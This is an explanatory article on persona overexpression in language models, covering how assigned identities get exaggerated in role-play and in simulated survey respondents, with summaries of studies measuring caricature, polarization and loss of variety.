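# Persona overexpression in language models given new identities

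## What it means for a model to overdo an assigned identity

Persona overexpression is the tendency of a language model to show an assigned identity or trait more strongly, more often or in more situations than the instruction and context call for. For example, a model told to play a pirate may answer a refund question entirely in pirate slang. Developers assign identities to models for games, tutoring, customer service and counselling, and social scientists assign them to simulate survey respondents. Exaggeration can spoil any of these uses, for example by making a counsellor theatrical or a simulated respondent's opinions stereotypical.

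### How a chat model comes to have a character

In the first phase of training, called pre-training, a large language model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of writing. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given and has no settled character. *The many masks LLMs wear*, an explainer from Understanding AI, gives the example of a base model that receives the question "What's the capital of France?" and continues with similar questions about Germany and Italy, because lists of such questions are common in its training text. If the same question appears between a user label and an assistant label, the model answers it, because text in that format usually continues with an answer.

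To predict text well, a language model has to model the people in it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the base model to an author who has to work out what each character in a story wants and believes, and calls these simulated characters personas. To continue a speech by Barack Obama, the base model has to simulate Obama, and to continue a forum thread, it has to simulate the people arguing in it. The "assistant" in a dialogue is another of these characters, with little detail so far.

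Developers fill in that character through fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples or scores. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI first fine-tuned a model on chat sessions that people had written. It then hired 40 contractors to rank replies and used the rankings for reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring output more likely. This training produces the Assistant, the helpful and polite persona in which a chat model answers by default. Marks and colleagues argue that such training refines a character the model could already simulate and leaves the mechanism that simulates characters largely unchanged. They are unsure how complete this account is, and in particular whether anything besides the Assistant's traits drives the model's behaviour.

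An operator can also change the character without any training, by describing another one in the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the model processes before the user's messages. ChatGPT's first system prompt began "Assistant is a large language model trained by OpenAI"; in January 2023 OpenAI rewrote the opening to address the model as ChatGPT. An operator can also write "You are a mathematician", an example from *From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of role-playing systems. Text of this kind is an identity instruction. Chen and colleagues distinguish demographic personas (an occupation, an ethnic group, a personality type) from established characters such as Socrates or Hermione Granger, and from profiles that a system builds out of one user's data. These differ greatly in how much the model has to fill in. "You are a mathematician"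 leaves nearly everything open, and Chen and colleagues note that role-play of demographic personas draws on "statistical stereotypes" in the model.

An identity instruction is also written before anyone knows what the user will ask. It usually specifies a trait but rarely specifies when the model should hold it back, so the model has to decide with each message whether to express it.

### Intensity, frequency and scope

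*Controlling and Assessing Appropriate Persona Use in LLM-based Dialogue Generation* (Shin, Lee and Lim, 2026) describes the central problem as controlling when and how much a model reflects its persona. Both can be measured by how strongly a trait shows (intensity), how often it shows (frequency), and whether it shows where it is irrelevant (scope).

Intensity is a property of a single reply. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, illustrates it with sample answers from an Assistant that is supposed to be curious. A user wonders how the planets keep circling the sun. The approved answer calls this remarkable and explains gravity and inertia. The spec counts a flat statement of the mechanism as a violation. It also rejects an answer, labeled "Overshoots fascination", in which each orbit is "meticulously choreographed" into an "elliptical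 dance". The physics is the same in all three, so telling them apart requires judging their manner rather than checking facts. Researchers often use an LLM judge for this, a language model that scores or compares the output of other models.

When the persona is a kind of person, this excess overlaps with what *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) calls caricature. A caricature sets the persona apart from the default and exaggerates the differences.

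A reviewer who reads one reply at a time can approve every reply and still miss a habit that is only visible across many. For example, OpenAI's models began putting goblins in their metaphors. A single goblin could be charming, as the company wrote in *Where the goblins came from* (2026), but the models used them more and more often.

Scope is the set of situations an instruction is meant to cover. Even a mild, rare trait can appear where the instruction doesn't apply. In one example from OpenAI, a user asks for an explanation of cloud computing in a Mexican accent, and the model builds the explanation around a tortilla factory. In another, a user hearing about Mount Everest asks for a Nepalese accent, and the model makes a remark about brave sherpas instead of giving the mountain's height. Both users asked for a change of pronunciation, but the model also changed the content.

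ChatGPT users can select a personality, such as Friendly or Cynical, from a menu. OpenAI says on its help page that an email draft, a résumé or a piece of code should follow the request and its context, and need not match the chosen personality. The sample replies on the same page suggest that the personality may still affect the conversation around the work, as long as it stays out of the work itself. When a user asks for a ping-pong game in a single file, the Cynical reply jokes about having to install 300 things to move a ball, but the joke is in the message that introduces the file.

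Shin and colleagues tested scope directly by giving four models short persona facts from PersonaChat, a dataset of everyday conversation, and examining their replies to messages whose topic matched none of those facts. On a score for irrelevant or excessive use of the persona, replies averaged 0.598 when the model had no persona, 0.822 when it had one off-topic fact and 0.898 when it had the whole description. The score evidently has a high baseline, so the increase matters more than the absolute values. Across the same conditions, a standard measure of persona consistency rose from 0.112 to 0.919. The condition with the most overuse therefore scored highest on consistency, and a developer who selects models by that measure may well be selecting for exaggeration.

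Penalising only overuse rewards models for underusing the persona. On messages that called for the persona, models that had none got better overuse scores. Shin and colleagues therefore propose a measure that compares the topics of a message with the topics of the reply. It averages the results separately for messages that invite the persona and messages that don't, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. The harmonic mean is low if either average is low, so a model cannot score well by never mentioning its persona.

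Ritual use is the repetition of a marker, such as a catchphrase or a named framework, without letting it change the substance of the answer. For example, a model instructed to reason by some decision framework may announce the framework in every reply and then give the advice it would have given anyway. *PersonaArena* (2026), a simulation for testing role-play, includes a similar complaint about one transcript, that key information comes back almost word for word "without leading to a clearer judgment or commitment". A simple check is to delete the marker and see whether the advice still reads the same. If it does, the marker had no effect on the advice, and the trait may be present only in the wording.

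### An invented example: the captain and the tax spreadsheet

In an invented example, a system prompt reads, "You are Mara, a retired ship's captain, blunt, who sometimes says 'steady as she goes'." A user needs help with a tax spreadsheet. The deductible expenses in cells D2 to D40 add up to zero, although every cell has an amount in it, probably because the program is treating the amounts as text.

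One possible reply ignores the persona:

> Great question! It looks like your spreadsheet is treating these amounts as text, which SUM leaves out. Select D2 to D40, click the warning icon and choose Convert to Number. Let me know if I can help with anything else!

Another integrates it:

> Your sheet is treating the amounts as text, so SUM skips them. You can fix this by selecting D2 to D40, clicking the warning icon and choosing Convert to Number. I'd then check the new total against your receipts, since the sheet has been wrong once and your name is on the return.

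And another overdoes it:

> Ahoy, sailor! Forty years on the bridge taught me to spot a ship taking on water, and yours is listing badly. Column D is flying the colours of text, so SUM sails right past it. Haul up D2 to D40, hit the warning icon and Convert to Number, and you'll make harbour before the taxman's storm. Steady as she goes!

Each reply contains the same correct repair. The overdone one fails on intensity because it has a sea term in every sentence. It also fails on scope because the sea terms get into the working instructions, where the user has to translate "haul up" back into "select". The system prompt also describes Mara as blunt, but this reply is the longest and least direct, so the sea language has displaced another part of her description. Her catchphrase is harder to fault. The prompt allows it "sometimes", so a single use isn't evidence of overdoing it, though ending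 twenty replies in a row with it would break the instruction.

Removing the nautical language from the overdone reply leaves the default Assistant's advice, so the persona changes only the wording. In the integrated reply, the persona also contributes to the advice, because removing Mara would remove the curt order to check the total before signing.

However, nothing in the integrated reply identifies the speaker as a sea captain, and a terse Assistant could have written it. A judge who sees only this message might reasonably mark the persona as absent, and the "Ahoy" reply would score highest on any measure that rewards visible persona content. Evidence of integration comes from answers to a range of questions, in which Mara is as blunt about a bad business plan as about a bad formula and talks about ships when they come up.

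Some questions are harder than the spreadsheet example because they seem to call for the trait. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests whether chatbots bring stored facts about a user into answers that don't need them. It separates queries wholly outside the user's interests from "baiting" queries, which superficially resemble those interests but are about something else. For Mara, a question about shipping costs in an online shop would be bait, because it mentions shipping but is about postage.

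Overexpression can also take the form of ordinary professional habits. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) describes a user who asked for a regular expression (a search pattern) to find mentions of a 13th-month salary in German and forbade commas in the response. Without a persona, the model returned only the pattern. With an "analyst" persona, it added professional explanation and broke the user's rule. Explaining is a good habit in an analyst, but this user's instructions didn't allow for it.

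### Drift, factual error and exaggeration on request

Persona drift occurs when a model loses its assigned persona, or slides into another, over a conversation. A model playing Mara has drifted if it sounds like the default Assistant by the fortieth message, but it can overdo her from the first message. Anthropic studied drift away from the Assistant persona by simulating thousands of conversations with three openly available models and tracking an internal measure of how Assistant-like each model was. The models stayed in character in coding conversations but drifted steadily away from the Assistant in therapy-style conversations and philosophical conversations about the nature of AI.

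A reply is overexpressed only if its excess can be traced to something in the identity instruction. A flamboyant style can also result from drift, in which the model loses the traits it was assigned. *PersonaArena* describes Henry Long, a pragmatic supermarket owner whose language turns abstract and literary as he discusses tyres in a service waiting room. The style is excessive, but nothing in his assigned identity called for it, so this is drift. Anthropic's researchers saw something similar when they pushed models' internal activity far from the Assistant persona. Some models shifted into theatrical, mystical prose whatever the prompt.

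Factual errors about a character are a separate fault from overdoing the character. Chen and colleagues distinguish a character's knowledge from its speech patterns and personality, and a model can get any one of these wrong alone. If Mara mentions in a measured tone that her ship leaves on Monday, she has contradicted the word "retired". Her forty years on the bridge are also made up, but OpenAI's *Model Spec* exempts role-play from literal truth where a reasonable user would not expect it. The exemption does not cover invented evidence in a real answer. In another case from *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, adding a persona led to more detailed, expert-sounding work but also to unsupported citations and institutional details, and one of the study's reliability scores fell from 5.0 to 2.6. An evaluator would still need to score the expert manner and the factual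 errors separately.

Sometimes the user wants the exaggeration. In a comedy sketch or a game, the full "Ahoy" reply that ruined the tax question may be the right one. The user can even specify how often a feature should appear. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for rap lyrics about cats with the same swear word in every line, and the approved answer supplies them. But asking for a voice is not the same as asking for a stereotype, as the tortilla factory example shows, so a reply has to be judged by what this user asked for in this setting.

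Judges differ over that standard. *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of subjectivity in LLM judges, includes a test item in which a user greets Obi-Wan Kenobi, the Jedi master from *Star Wars*. One reply is a disclaimer that it comes from an AI program, and the other is written in character and addresses the user as a young Padawan. Six of seven human raters preferred the role-play, and the seventh chose no winner. Among 21 LLM judges, 12 preferred the disclaimer, although 18 found the role-play more interesting. A single greeting cannot establish a general bias, and a split of 12 to 9 is close, but a model's score for staying in character can depend on which LLM judge a researcher uses.

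## Measuring exaggeration in simulated people

Disagreement between judges matters more in social science than when the persona is a fictional character. Social scientists ask a model to answer a survey as, say, a retired Hispanic woman and then treat the answers as data. If the model exaggerates the persona, the data are wrong. Researchers in this field have therefore developed measures that depend less on judges' taste. Some compare a persona's text with the model's default text, and others compare its answers with those of real people who fit the same description.

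### Distance from the model's own defaults

CoMPosT (Cheng et al., 2023) was the first systematic method for detecting caricature in simulated people. It scores two parts of a caricature separately: individuation, which is how easily the persona's text can be distinguished from default text, and exaggeration, which is how much the persona's distinguishing features displace the topic.

The procedure starts with two sets of reference texts. For a simulated nonbinary person commenting on computers, for example, the default-persona set contains comments on computers by "a person", with no further description, and the default-topic set contains comments by a nonbinary person with no topic specified.

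A classifier is then trained to distinguish the nonbinary person's comments on computers from the default persona's. It uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It is trained on 80% of the texts and tested on the remaining 20%, where guessing would get half right. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the persona has made no detectable difference and the procedure stops. If it does better, the comments may be caricatures, but that is not yet established, since people of different backgrounds do hold different opinions on some topics.

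To measure exaggeration, Cheng and colleagues look for words that are significantly more common in one reference set than in the other. They represent each word by the average embedding of the sentences that contain it. Subtracting the average of the topic words from the average of the persona words gives an axis that runs from the topic towards the persona. The cosine similarity between a text's embedding and this axis, a number from −1 to 1, shows how far the text leans towards the persona. Raw similarities are hard to compare across topics, so the last step rescales them against the two reference sets:

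exaggeration = (*s* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*)

Here *s* is the average similarity of the simulation under test, *a* that of the default-persona texts and *b* that of the default-topic texts. A score of 0 means that the text reads like anybody's comment on the topic, and a score of 1 means that it reads like the persona writing without a set topic. For example, if *a* is −0.10, *b* is 0.30 and *s* is 0.18, the exaggeration score is 0.28 / 0.40, or 0.70, which places the simulation 70% of the way from the default-persona texts to the default-topic texts.

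Cheng and colleagues applied the method to GPT-4 with 15 personas: five racial or ethnic groups, three genders, three political positions, three ages and the neutral "person". In an online-forum setting, the personas commented on 30 pairs of topics, one general and one specific, such as "abortion" and "should abortion be legal?". In an interview setting, they answered 30 contentious questions from opinion surveys. GPT-4 produced 100 texts for every combination.

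The classifier distinguished every persona from the default better than chance, and in the interviews its average accuracy was above 95% for each one. Exaggeration varied more. It was highest on general, uncontroversial topics, especially health, followed by philosophy and religion. When Cheng and colleagues wrote health topics at five levels of detail, the scores fell as the topics became more specific. A broad topic gives the model little to write about, so it probably writes about the persona instead. In the forum setting, scores were highest for the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas and lowest for men and women. On computers and electronics, for example, GPT-4's nonbinary commenters wrote about identity and activism, whereas its commenters labeled only "a person" wrote about computers.

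A low score doesn't rule out stereotypes. GPT-4's simulated women scored low even though their comments contained gender stereotypes. In one comment, written without a stated topic, a simulated woman praised her new vacuum cleaner. The method also uses only text from one model, with no human respondents. A score of 0.70 for a conservative persona therefore shows that GPT-4 moved most of the way from its generic commenter to its generic conservative, but not whether actual conservatives would have written something similar.

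### Comparison with people who fit the description

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues compared simulated political attitudes with those of real people. They described 7,530 respondents from the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Study to ChatGPT 3.5, giving each person's age, race, gender, income, party, ideology and a few other attributes. The model then rated groups such as liberals, conservatives and Muslims from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), 30 times for each respondent.

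Every overall average fell within a standard deviation of the human average, and the ranking of the groups was largely right. But averaging over the parties hid how extreme the simulated partisans were. When Bisbee and colleagues split the respondents by party and race, the simulated partisans were often 10 to 20 points more extreme than the real ones. Simulated Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than actual Democrats did.

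Simulated respondents also differed too little from one another within each group. Bisbee and colleagues showed how the two errors compound by calculating how many partisans a pollster would need to interview for an 80% chance of detecting that Americans' preference for their own party over the other had grown since 2012. In the human data, the preference had grown by 7.8 points, with a standard deviation of 31.4, so the pollster would need 129 people. In ChatGPT's data, it had grown by 12.5 points, with a standard deviation of 16.1, so a pollster who planned a survey from that data would interview only 16 people, far too few to reliably detect the change in the human data.

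These results come from prompts that began "You are a ...". With "I am a ...", the polarization was less exaggerated, but the average error was larger. Bisbee and colleagues cite earlier research in which people overestimated polarization when guessing others' attitudes. The second-person prompt may therefore elicit answers closer to an outsider's guess about Democrats than to what Democrats say.

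In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested whether models given an identity answer more like members of that group or like outsiders imitating it. They collected both kinds of answer from 3,200 people and compared them with answers from four models, covering 16 identities and using six measures of similarity. On the question of what life is like for the group in American society, the persona with impaired vision was significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons, the nonbinary persona in 16 and the White persona in 23. The effect didn't appear in more constrained tasks, such as explaining whether a message is toxic.

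Some of the answers clearly overexpress the persona. Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". This is a failure of scope, because a visually impaired person's view of immigration need not involve eyesight. Llama-2, playing a Black woman, opened most of its answers with "Oh, girl", which is a failure of frequency.

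Wang and colleagues attribute the models' outsider perspective to their training data. Web text rarely includes its author's identity, and text that names an identity is often written by people who don't share it. If so, a prompt that implies an identity without naming it should produce answers more like the group's own. When they replaced identity labels with names common in the group, such as "Darnell Pierre" for "Black man", Black personas' answers usually moved closer to what Black participants had written. The names didn't have the same effect for White personas.

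The models' answers were also less varied than those of the people in each group. Across 100 answers to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of five possible categories. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choice is, did not fix this. GPT-4 became incoherent at a temperature of 1.4, and its answers were still less varied than people's on every measure that reflects meaning.

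### One simulated respondent for each real one

Comparing groups cannot show how closely a description should determine one person's answer. Two Polish women of 47 with the same schooling and stated values will still disagree about many things. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured how much disagreement a model allows between such similar people. They drew 14,000 respondents from the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, and turned each respondent's survey answers into a persona with 31 attributes: the country, nine facts such as age, education and health, and 21 ratings of personal values such as following rules or being rich. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then played each persona and answered 15 other questions from the survey, and Suchecki and Florès compared their answers with the real person's.

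For each question, Suchecki and Florès fitted a regression that predicts the answer from the 31 attributes, once for the people and once for each model. R² is the share of the variance in the answers that the regression explains. A high R² can mean either that the persona has a large effect or that the answers hardly vary for any other reason. They therefore also multiplied R² by the variance of the model's answers and divided by the variance of the human answers. The result measures how much variance the persona produces, relative to the total variance of the human answers.

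An invented example shows why both numbers are necessary. Eight people rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agree that children should learn obedience. Four of them value following rules and four don't. The table compares their answers with three ways a model might simulate them.

| | Four who value rules | Four who don't | Variance | R² | Persona-driven variance in human units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
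| Real people | 5, 4, 3, 2 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.50 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Model gives group averages | 3.5 each | 2.5 each | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Model exaggerates the groups | 4 each | 2 each | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Model ignores the persona | 3 each | 3 each | 0 | none | 0 |

A model that gives everyone their group's average removes all variation within the groups, which raises its R² to 1, but it doesn't exaggerate the difference between the groups. Its persona-driven variance stays at 0.17, the human value. This variance rises only if the model pushes the groups further apart or separates people by traits that hardly divide them in reality.

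The actual results resemble the exaggerating model. Suchecki and Florès report these averages over the 15 questions:

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance of answers, in human units | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |
| Variance the persona explains | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Variance left over | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| R² | 0.192 | 0.695 | 0.731 |
| Effective dimensions | 9.67 | 5.03 | 5.31 |
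| Correlation with the matched person | – | 0.279 | 0.259 |

The persona produces 3.2 times as much variation in Gemini's answers as the same attributes do among people, and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5-mini's. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination, which is separate from a loss of variety. GPT-5-mini's answers vary less overall than Gemini's, and the persona explains a larger share of that variation (a higher R²), but Gemini's answers differ more between personas in absolute terms. On six of the 15 questions, Gemini's answers varied more than people's did.

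The excess was greatest on questions about authority and social trust. On whether children should learn obedience, persona-driven variance was about 1.22 for both models, compared with 0.228 for people. Differences between personas alone therefore exceeded all the variation among real respondents. On whether most people can be trusted, Gemini's figure was 1.213, compared with 0.172 for people, although none of the 21 values is about trusting others.

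When the persona contained a value close in meaning to the question, the models usually weighted it heavily. About two thirds of GPT-5-mini's predictable variation on obedience came from the rating for following rules alone. On income redistribution, the rating for equal treatment accounted for 67% of GPT-5-mini's predictable variation, compared with 14% of people's. The best predictor for people was the country they lived in, which has no obvious link to the wording of the question.

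A person who values equality may still distrust the government that would carry out redistribution. The model's opinions follow from its stated values with few such complications. Readers can't detect this overexpression from a single answer, because it is ordinary for someone who values equality to agree strongly with redistribution.

Interest in politics was the main exception. GPT-5-mini chose "Quite interested" for 89% of its personas and Gemini for 80%, compared with a third of real respondents. One in five real respondents said they were not at all interested, compared with one in a thousand simulated respondents. Because nearly all the simulated answers fell in the same category, they varied little between personas, and both models fell below the human figure. Their results on this question are close to the last row of the invented table.

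### Typical answers and individual people

The number of dimensions in the results table measures how independent a respondent's answers are of one another. It would be 15 if all 15 answers were independent and 1 if they all rose and fell together. It is calculated as the square of the sum of the correlation matrix's eigenvalues, divided by the sum of their squares. People scored nearly ten and both models about five, so knowing a few of a simulated respondent's answers reveals much more about the rest than it would with a real person. The models may have so few dimensions because they base their answers to many different questions on the same few values, which makes those answers move together.

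The simulated answers correlated only weakly with the real person's answers, averaging 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. An ordinary regression, trained on other people's answers and given the same 31 attributes, reached 0.44, so gaps in the descriptions don't fully explain the models' weak correlations.

The models did better at predicting the typical answer for each profile, which Suchecki and Florès estimated with that regression. The models' answers correlated with it at 0.59 and 0.55, and real people's at 0.44. The models also had biases across all their personas, such as more interest in politics and more concern about the climate, averaging about half a human standard deviation. Before correction for these biases, Gemini's answers were slightly further from the typical answer than real people's were. After correction, both models' answers were closer, so the models matched how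 typical answers vary between profiles better than they matched the overall level of those answers.

Asking the same persona several times does not restore the missing differences between individuals. Suchecki and Florès put every question to 1,000 of the GPT-5-mini personas three times, in separate conversations. About 70% of the pairs of answers were identical. The variation between runs was only 12% of the variation among people that the attributes leave unexplained. It was also random, so it differed from run to run, whereas a real person who departs from type usually has lasting reasons.

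For each question, they also withheld the three attributes with the greatest influence on GPT-5-mini's answers, either by deleting the lines or by replacing the values with "not recorded". Persona-driven variance fell from 0.427 to 0.230 with deletion and to 0.219 with the placeholder. The similar results suggest that the drop came from the lost information rather than the shorter prompt.

Answers became less varied when the descriptions were vaguer, and the share of the most common answer rose from 45% to 55% on average. The 28 remaining attributes gained influence, but this made up for only 14% to 19% of the influence lost. In an earlier run, Suchecki and Florès had removed attributes one at a time, and on 13 of the 15 questions the second most influential attribute became the most influential once the first was gone. This suggests that if a persona writer cuts the most overplayed trait,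 the model may overplay the next one instead.

### How much of the gap is noise in human answers?

A low R² for people may partly reflect noise in the survey, since no description could predict when people will tick the wrong box, misread a question or change their minds from week to week. Suchecki and Florès tested this objection by dividing each R² by an assumed reliability, meaning the share of variance in the answers that isn't noise. If human answers are 70% reliable, the human figure rises from 0.192 to 0.274. The same correction for GPT-5-mini, based on its repeated runs, gives 0.880. For the gap to close on the median question, human reliability would have to be as low as 22%.

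That is implausible for an established survey, although the human reliabilities are assumptions, since nobody interviewed these respondents twice. Random noise in the answers also leaves the ratios of 3.2 and 2.4 in human units about the same, because it adds to the total variance of people's answers but not to the part that the attributes explain.

The correction does not cover noise in the attributes. The 21 value ratings are also survey answers, and they can be wrong. A respondent who carelessly ticked "like me" for following rules will not answer like a rule-follower, but the model will answer as if the rating were accurate. This must account for some of the gap, but the ratings would need to contain a great deal of error to account for all of it, since they explain 0.072 of the variance in people's answers and 0.351 in GPT-5-mini's.

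The format of the prompt could also have strengthened the effect. Suchecki and Florès always put the value ratings last, directly before the question, and a different layout might reduce the weight of the values. They wrote every prompt in English and told the model to play "a consumer", although most of the questions were political or social. Florès founded a company that sells synthetic survey samples, so the finding that such samples cannot replace individuals runs against his commercial interest.

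### Exaggerated differences and vanishing ones

Other evidence seems to point the opposite way. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that models given very different personas often behave alike, which they call persona collapse. The researchers wrote 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes such as age, politics, hobbies and physical appearance. Eight models played these personas while answering a 44-item personality questionnaire, judging 131 moral scenarios and writing short self-introductions. Answers from 2,058 Americans served as a reference for the questionnaire.

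One measure of how much of the human range a model covers treats each person's 44 answers as a point in space and counts the share of people with at least one simulated respondent in their neighbourhood. The best model, Qwen3-4B, covered 80% of people, and the worst covered 6%. In seven of the eight models, the simulated respondents also clustered more tightly than people did. Adding more personas, up to 1,100, barely improved coverage because the new ones mostly landed near the old ones.

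Collapse, where a persona doesn't change the model's answers, is the reverse of overexpression. It was most obvious in the moral judgements. Qwen3-4B gave the same rating for every persona on 17 of the 131 scenarios. A persona's political ideology explained no more than 0.5% of the variance on average in any model. In one example from Xiao and colleagues, the most conservative and most liberal groups of personas, both played by Qwen3-32B, concentrate on the same neutral rating.

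The same models exaggerated on the personality questionnaire. Each persona had an assigned level for each trait, such as high or low extraversion. Xiao and colleagues measured the gap between the high and low groups with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. Every model that followed its assigned levels closely, with a rank correlation above 0.9, had an average *d* above 6, and Qwen3-32B's was 13.7. The researchers note that psychologists usually find gaps of 0.1 to 0.5 between human groups, and that a *d* of 2 is conventionally called "huge".

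That comparison somewhat overstates the exaggeration, because the human gaps are between groups such as men and women, which weren't selected for personality. If a researcher sorted people by a normally distributed trait score and compared the top third with the bottom third, *d* would be about 4. Two of the eight models are near that value, at 4.1 and 4.2. The values from 7.7 to 13.7 are well above it and mean that nearly all the "high" personas gave almost the same extreme answers.

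Exaggeration and collapse can therefore occur together, as in the third row of the invented obedience table, where the gap between the groups doubles while the differences within each group disappear. A model that responds to only two or three of 26 attributes will exaggerate the differences between personas that differ on those attributes and erase the differences between personas that differ only on the others. The self-introductions give some idea of which attributes drop out. On average, the models mentioned the persona's gender in 89% of the introductions and country in 86%, but age in only 30% and social class in 23%.

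An attribute's influence also depends on the question, so the same model can exaggerate a persona in one task and ignore it in the next. The personality items are almost direct questions about traits in the persona's description, while moral scenarios don't correspond so obviously to anything in it. This fits Suchecki and Florès's finding that an attribute had the most influence when its meaning was close to the question's. It may help explain why obedience produced huge differences between personas and interest in politics produced hardly any. However, both studies rely mainly on questionnaires, and a persona's description of itself doesn't reliably predict how it will act.

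High fidelity to assigned traits thus came with polarization, but low fidelity does not solve the problem. MiniMax-M2-Her, a role-playing model, had the lowest fidelity and a modest *d* of 1.1, but its answers varied in ways that people's do not and reached only 6% of the human neighbourhoods.

### Do newer models do better?

Wang and colleagues expected both problems, the outsider's voice and the loss of variety, to persist for as long as developers train models to predict web text. Their argument is sound for the outsider's voice, since newer models still learn from text that rarely identifies its author. It is weaker for the loss of variety, because it relies on the claim that training rewards the most likely answer. The usual training objective, cross-entropy, instead rewards probabilities that match the frequencies in the text, so a base model should in principle learn the whole spread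 of opinion.

Later training may reduce the variety in simulated people's answers. Suchecki and Florès cite 2026 work by Grief-Albert and colleagues in which base models matched the distribution of human survey answers more closely than the chat models built from them. Further training on role-play doesn't necessarily restore the variety. Xiao and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B reached 47% of human neighbourhoods on the questionnaire, while a version fine-tuned on literary characters reached only 16%.

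Newer and larger models have not consistently exaggerated less. Among the Qwen3 models that Xiao and colleagues tested, the average gap between high and low traits grew from 4.2 in the smallest to 13.7 in the largest. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues compared two generations of OpenAI models on a different task. They gave each model answers to a personality test and asked it to invent a matching person, including age, gender and politics. They then changed the answers to give the highest possible score for psychoticism, which in this test covers hostility and nonconformity. The share of nonbinary people rose from 29% to 89% with GPT-4o but stayed below 1% with the older GPT-3.5. The newer model therefore showed a stereotype that the older one did not, although the people GPT-3.5 invented were hardly representative, since about 90% were women whatever the scores.

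More detailed personas have not always been much more accurate. In a series of 19 studies by Peng and colleagues (2026), simulated respondents given a person's answers to more than 500 questions had an accuracy of 0.748, against 0.746 for those given only demographic facts. The more detailed respondents' answers correlated with the real people's answers at about 0.2. The kind of detail may matter more than the amount. Suchecki and Florès mention an earlier experiment in which models given the transcript of a two-hour interview predicted a person's survey answers better than models given only demographic facts.

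These results don't establish how the most capable models of late 2026 behave. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash are small models from 2025, and Xiao and colleagues tested no general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

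## Catchphrases and repeated mannerisms in role-played characters

Social scientists detect exaggeration by comparing thousands of simulated answers, but someone playing a game can notice it within minutes when a shopkeeper ends every conversation with the same line. Television fans use the term "flanderization" for a character's gradual reduction to one exaggerated trait. It comes from Ned Flanders of *The Simpsons*, who began as a kind neighbour whose religious faith was one part of his personality and over the years became a one-dimensional zealot. *Deflanderization for Game Dialogue* (Buakhaw, Kerdthaisong and colleagues, 2025) applied the word to language models that play game characters.

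A plausible explanation is that a model fills the gaps in a short description with stereotypes, displays whatever the description mentions, copies any sample lines, and then repeats what it has already said. Researchers have tested the repetition in controlled experiments, though on ordinary text rather than on characters. The evidence for the other three behaviors comes from indirect tests, anecdotes and developers' experience.

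### Filling in a short description

A description of a few hundred words can't specify how a person would talk about most subjects. In *Alignment Fine-tuning is Character Writing*, the blogger guive wrote a 300-word description of a story's main character and asked a model to respond as she would. The description mentioned that she was half French, and the model answered the first message by talking about wine and cheese, which were irrelevant to the message. After guive put the full story into the prompt, the model could play her well even in situations far removed from the plot.

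According to guive, a model given so little information can only fall back on crude stereotypes. Some characters on Character.AI, a service for chatting with characters, turn out well even though users write descriptions of about the same length. But many of those characters, such as Batman, come from films, games and books, and guive suspects that the model has already learned about them from fan fiction, so a short description only has to identify them.

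This is one person's experience with one character. The story used as the remedy contained more information than the description, but it also showed the woman speaking and acting instead of only stating facts about her, so a longer list of facts might not have helped.

If prior knowledge makes up for a thin description, models given thin descriptions should play famous characters better than invented ones. Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of character using full descriptions in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*. They wrote profiles of 109 characters from well-known films, dramas and animations and of 102 newly invented characters, all with the same 28 fields. Five open-weight models then played them on two benchmarks: PersonaGym, where a character answers interview questions one at a time, and CoSER, where several characters act out a scene.

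Models scored almost the same with famous characters as with invented ones. On PersonaGym, where scores were around 4.5, the two groups never differed by more than 0.07. On CoSER, all five models scored higher with the invented characters, but the difference was statistically significant for only one model. Every model scored clearly lower with immoral characters than with moral ones, so the benchmarks could detect differences between characters.

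However, these profiles averaged 551 words for the invented characters and 622 for the famous ones, and each contained well over a hundred separate facts. Jun and colleagues caution that familiarity may still matter when profiles are sparser, so their result is compatible with guive's story. The result suggests that a name adds little once the description is full. Wang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Driven Role-Playing*, found something similar when they replaced the names of characters from novels with aliases. With an ordinary persona prompt, the small model Qwen3-8B's replies stayed largely the same, scoring 8.67 out of 10 for consistency in English and 8.08 in Chinese.

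The claim that short descriptions cause stereotyped acting is therefore still a hypothesis. Testing it would require describing the same character to a model at several lengths and measuring the exaggeration at each, which neither of these studies did.

### Displaying what the description mentions

Readers of fiction usually assume that a detail is there for a reason, and a model may treat a detail like "half French" the same way. Many character descriptions encourage this by listing catchphrases. In *From Facts to Personas* (2026), the description of Fred Flintstone ends with "Yabba dabba doo!". In *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026), the profile of Vernon Dursley, Harry Potter's uncle, is a few lines long and includes three catchphrases, one of them "No funny business!". Neither description indicates how often the character should use a catchphrase.

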